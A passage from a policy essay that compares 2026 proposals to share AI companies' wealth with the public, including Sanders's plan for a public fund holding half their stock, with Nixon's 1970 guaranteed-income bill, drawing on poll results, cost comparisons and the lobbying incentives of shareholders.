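The coalition for sharing AI gains resembles that of 1970 in one respect. Politicians and executives agree on a slogan but disagree about nearly everything a bill would have to contain. *Tell Congress* (2026), a petition by the progressive group MoveOn, says that Altman and Amodei "seem to agree" that the public should have some equity in AI companies. Altman does support this, but at about a tenth of what the petition asks for. Amodei has written mostly about taxes, though he also mentioned investment accounts for everyone. In 1969 "welfare reform" covered a similar range, from Friedman's plan to abolish most social programs to Tobin's plan to keep the largest ones.

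Outbidding has started this time too, and the gap between the bids is wider than in 1970. The National Welfare Rights Organization asked for about 3.4 times Nixon's guarantee, while Sanders is asking for ten times the 5 percent that OpenAI's executives suggested. At 5 percent, payments would be about $100 a person even if every company in his bill gave shares. Democrats could reasonably call that too low, as Harris did with Nixon's $1,600 guarantee.

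Compromising on the amount would be harder than it was with Nixon's guarantee. A guarantee of $2,400 was worth 50 percent more than one of $1,600 to a family that kept its other benefits. A 25 percent stake would pay half as much as Sanders's 50 percent, but it would not provide most of the power he wants, because the other shareholders could outvote its holder.

Negotiators could separate a financial stake from control. In 2025 the government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A bill could combine a small financial stake with a similar veto over dangerous AI projects. But negotiators would struggle to agree on who holds the veto, because Democrats would not want to give it to Trump, and Trump would be unlikely to sign a bill that gave it to anyone else.

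The critics on the left are in a different position from the welfare rights campaign, which in principle would have supported a large enough guarantee. A larger stake makes their worry worse. Suppose a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent:

| | Public stake | Loss to the fund | Yearly payment lost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of each company | $700 billion | $70 billion | About $10 |
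| 50 percent of each company | $7 trillion | $700 billion | About $100 |

A member of Congress could more easily defend a rule that cost each constituent $10 a year than one that cost $100. Irwin and colleagues report that technology stocks fell sharply in the week of the election because investors feared that the Democratic victory would slow the building of data centers. If the Sanders fund had existed, people who voted to block a data center would have been voting for a smaller check.

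Business was split in 1970 as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce campaigned against Nixon's plan, while the National Association of Manufacturers supported it. Neither group would have paid for the plan directly, so they could easily take a position on principle. AI companies, by contrast, are being asked to give up their own shares, and OpenAI's support will probably last only as long as the request stays small.

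### Polls then and now

In 1965 Gallup asked whether the government should guarantee every family a minimum income instead of paying relief and welfare, and 19 percent were in favor. In 1968 it asked whether the government should make up the difference for a family of four earning less than $3,200 a year. This time 36 percent were in favor and 58 percent against. In the same survey, 78 percent favored guaranteeing enough work for a family to earn that amount.

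After Nixon announced his plan, Gallup found in August 1969 that 65 percent of people who had heard about it viewed it favorably and 20 percent unfavorably. Nixon's denial that it was a guaranteed income probably helped, but the support was shallow, as Moynihan later acknowledged.

In June 2026, Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 69 percent supported a plan to transfer half of the big AI companies' stock to a publicly owned wealth fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gizmodo reports that the question said the plan would "require" the companies to do this, so respondents knew it was compulsory. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) notes that support was 64 percent when the question mentioned that Sanders backed the plan. A five-point drop is small for a politician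 as divisive as Sanders. But respondents did not have to settle any of the hard choices that Schena (2026) says such a fund would require.

Another June survey by Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), produced a much lower number. It gave 1,000 people a list of policies and told them to check every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centers, with the money redistributed through "an AI dividend payment to all Americans." Free retraining came next at 37.3 percent. The two surveys' results are compatible because people choose fewer policies from a list than they approve when asked about each separately, and this survey proposed a tax rather than a transfer of stock. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people would demand a dividend without being prompted.

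Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 75 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Most groups preferred cash from a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned toward public ownership and retraining. In a survey by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, 74 percent of voters supported taxing AI companies if the money went to job training, and 59 percent did if it went to a universal basic income.

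| When | What people were asked about | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | A guaranteed minimum income instead of welfare | 19% |
| 1968 | Raising every family of four to $3,200 a year | 36% |
| 1968 | Guaranteeing enough work to earn $3,200 a year | 78% |
| 1969 | Nixon's plan, among people who had heard of it | 65% |
| 2026 | Requiring AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund | 69% |
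| 2026 | An AI tax and dividend, as one item on a list | 40% |
| Recent | A tax on AI companies to fund a basic income | 59% |
| Recent | A tax on AI companies to fund job training | 74% |

Americans still prefer paying people to work over paying them with nothing required in return, but the gap has narrowed from 42 points in 1968 to 15. Part of the change may come from the wording, since the recent questions specify that AI companies would pay, while the 1968 question left taxpayers to assume that they themselves would. No pollster seems to have repeated the 1968 question word for word, so nobody can say how much opinion has changed.

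Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to picture robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that most respondents still preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, even though their most popular answer to who should own the machines was every citizen, in equal shares. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned toward the basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters leaned toward jobs. A coalition that reached beyond committed Democrats would therefore lose support by leading with a basic income.

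The same firm tested how well support holds up once people have heard the opposing argument. For CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing AI's gains, it surveyed 56,000 people on 79 economic policies and recorded their views after they had read one sentence for and one against each policy. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 still had more supporters than opponents. Training and other job policies did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. An industry campaign against a real bill would be a much harsher test.

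Worry about AI is also widespread. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found in June that 71 percent of adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. This could give a dividend an advantage that Nixon's plan lacked, because many more people can now imagine needing one. It could just as easily help people who want to slow AI down. In Verasight's list, 17.7 percent of people checked a ban on the use of AI.

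### What is different this time

Some of the differences favor the AI plans. The most damaging objection in the 1970s was that people would stop working, and it applies much less to a dividend. Nixon's guarantee equaled the pay for 1,000 hours at the minimum wage of the time, and it shrank as a family earned more. Sanders's $4,100 for a family of four equals the pay for about 565 hours at today's federal minimum of $7.25, and a family that earned more would keep all of it. The distinction between the deserving and undeserving poor also matters less when everybody gets the same check, especially if people see it as a return on something they own, as most Alaskans see their oil dividend.

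The source of the money helps too, at least in polls. But the bill would also fall on people who do not think of themselves as owners of AI companies. Zuckerman notes that seven large technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500. Suppose a family has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index, and half the value of those seven companies comes from AI operations that the bill covers. The family would lose:

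$100,000 × ⅓ × ½ × ½ = about $8,300

If the fund paid the promised $4,100 a year, the family would be ahead in a little over two years. If AI companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund could pay only about $800 a year, and the family would need more than ten years to come out ahead. Pension funds for teachers and other public employees hold the same shares, so some unions would have mixed feelings too.

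The Sanders payments would be about 1.1 percent of national output today, compared with about 0.4 percent in 1970 for Nixon's extra $4 billion.

| | Nixon's plan | Sanders's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $4 billion extra | $350 billion |
| National output | $1.07 trillion | About $32 trillion |
| Share of output | 0.4 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Who gets the money | Poor families with children | Everyone |
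| Who pays | Federal taxpayers | Shareholders of AI companies |

A fund that cost the same share of the economy as Nixon's plan would pay about $350 a person. To make the larger payments, the government would first have to take shares worth $7 trillion, more than a fifth of a year's economic output, while Nixon asked for nothing comparable.

The people who would pay are also far better organized. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that a policy is hard to enact when its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall on a few, because those few have a strong reason to fight it and everyone else has little reason to fight for it. Anthropic's seven co-founders owned shares worth about $140 billion at the company's initial price, or $20 billion each on average. Sanders's bill would cost each of them about $10 billion, while a typical supporter would gain about $1,000 a year.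 The co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, but they would not get to choose where the money taken by the bill went.

Private shareholders have a very large incentive to lobby against the bill. If they expect to lose $7 trillion if it passes, lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $70 billion to them, nearly a thousand times what all the AI groups spent on the 2026 elections. Sanders told reporters that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents already hinders talks with executives.

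In 1970 the opponents had no such fortune at stake, and they won by controlling the Senate Finance Committee. Its next chairman will probably be Wyden, who has his own plan to tax data centers. He is much friendlier to taxing AI than Long was to a guaranteed income. But Long also had his own plan, and he preferred it to everyone else's for ten years.

Unlike taxpayers in 1970, AI companies can threaten to leave. They can also argue that sharing their gains would hand the industry to a rival country, an argument nobody made against a guaranteed income. Leading the Future already says that regulation helps China. The gains are also uncertain. Congress knew roughly what the income tax would bring in, but the value of an AI fund would change daily with the stock market. Members could disagree in good faith about whether a fund valued at $7 trillion was inflated by a bubble.

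### Are the 1970s the wrong precedent?

The best argument for ignoring Nixon's bill is that most voters would have paid for benefits to a poor minority, while a rich minority would fund an AI dividend for everyone. On this view, Congress would act much more as it did in March 2020, when the pandemic had closed businesses and millions of people were losing their jobs through no fault of their own. The Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief bill that sent most adults $1,200, and the first payments arrived about three weeks after the bill passed. Conservatives who had for decades opposed giving cash to people out of work voted for it. If AI destroyed jobs quickly, the unemployed would include accountants, programmers and lawyers, who vote, know their representatives and are hard to portray as lazy.

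This is a strong argument that Congress would send money, and the record of 1970 offers little evidence against it. Long had never faced a sudden collapse in white-collar employment. Nixon's bill also dealt with people who had been poor for years, so senators could take as long as they wanted.

The 2020 checks are a weaker argument about sharing AI profits. Congress borrowed the money for them, so no industry had a reason to fight them. The checks were also temporary, and Congress let the enlarged child payments of 2021 lapse after six months. If Congress followed this example in an AI crisis, it would probably borrow again. Families would get help, the companies would keep their shares, and the government would owe more. To get a share of the profits, Congress would have to pass a separate law over organized opposition, and the emergency checks might reduce the pressure to do so.

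A crisis could also strengthen the case for taking shares. In 2008 and 2009 the government received stock in banks and carmakers it rescued, and the owners were in no position to refuse. AI companies might be able to refuse, because if their products had caused the layoffs, they would probably be richer than ever when Congress asked for shares.
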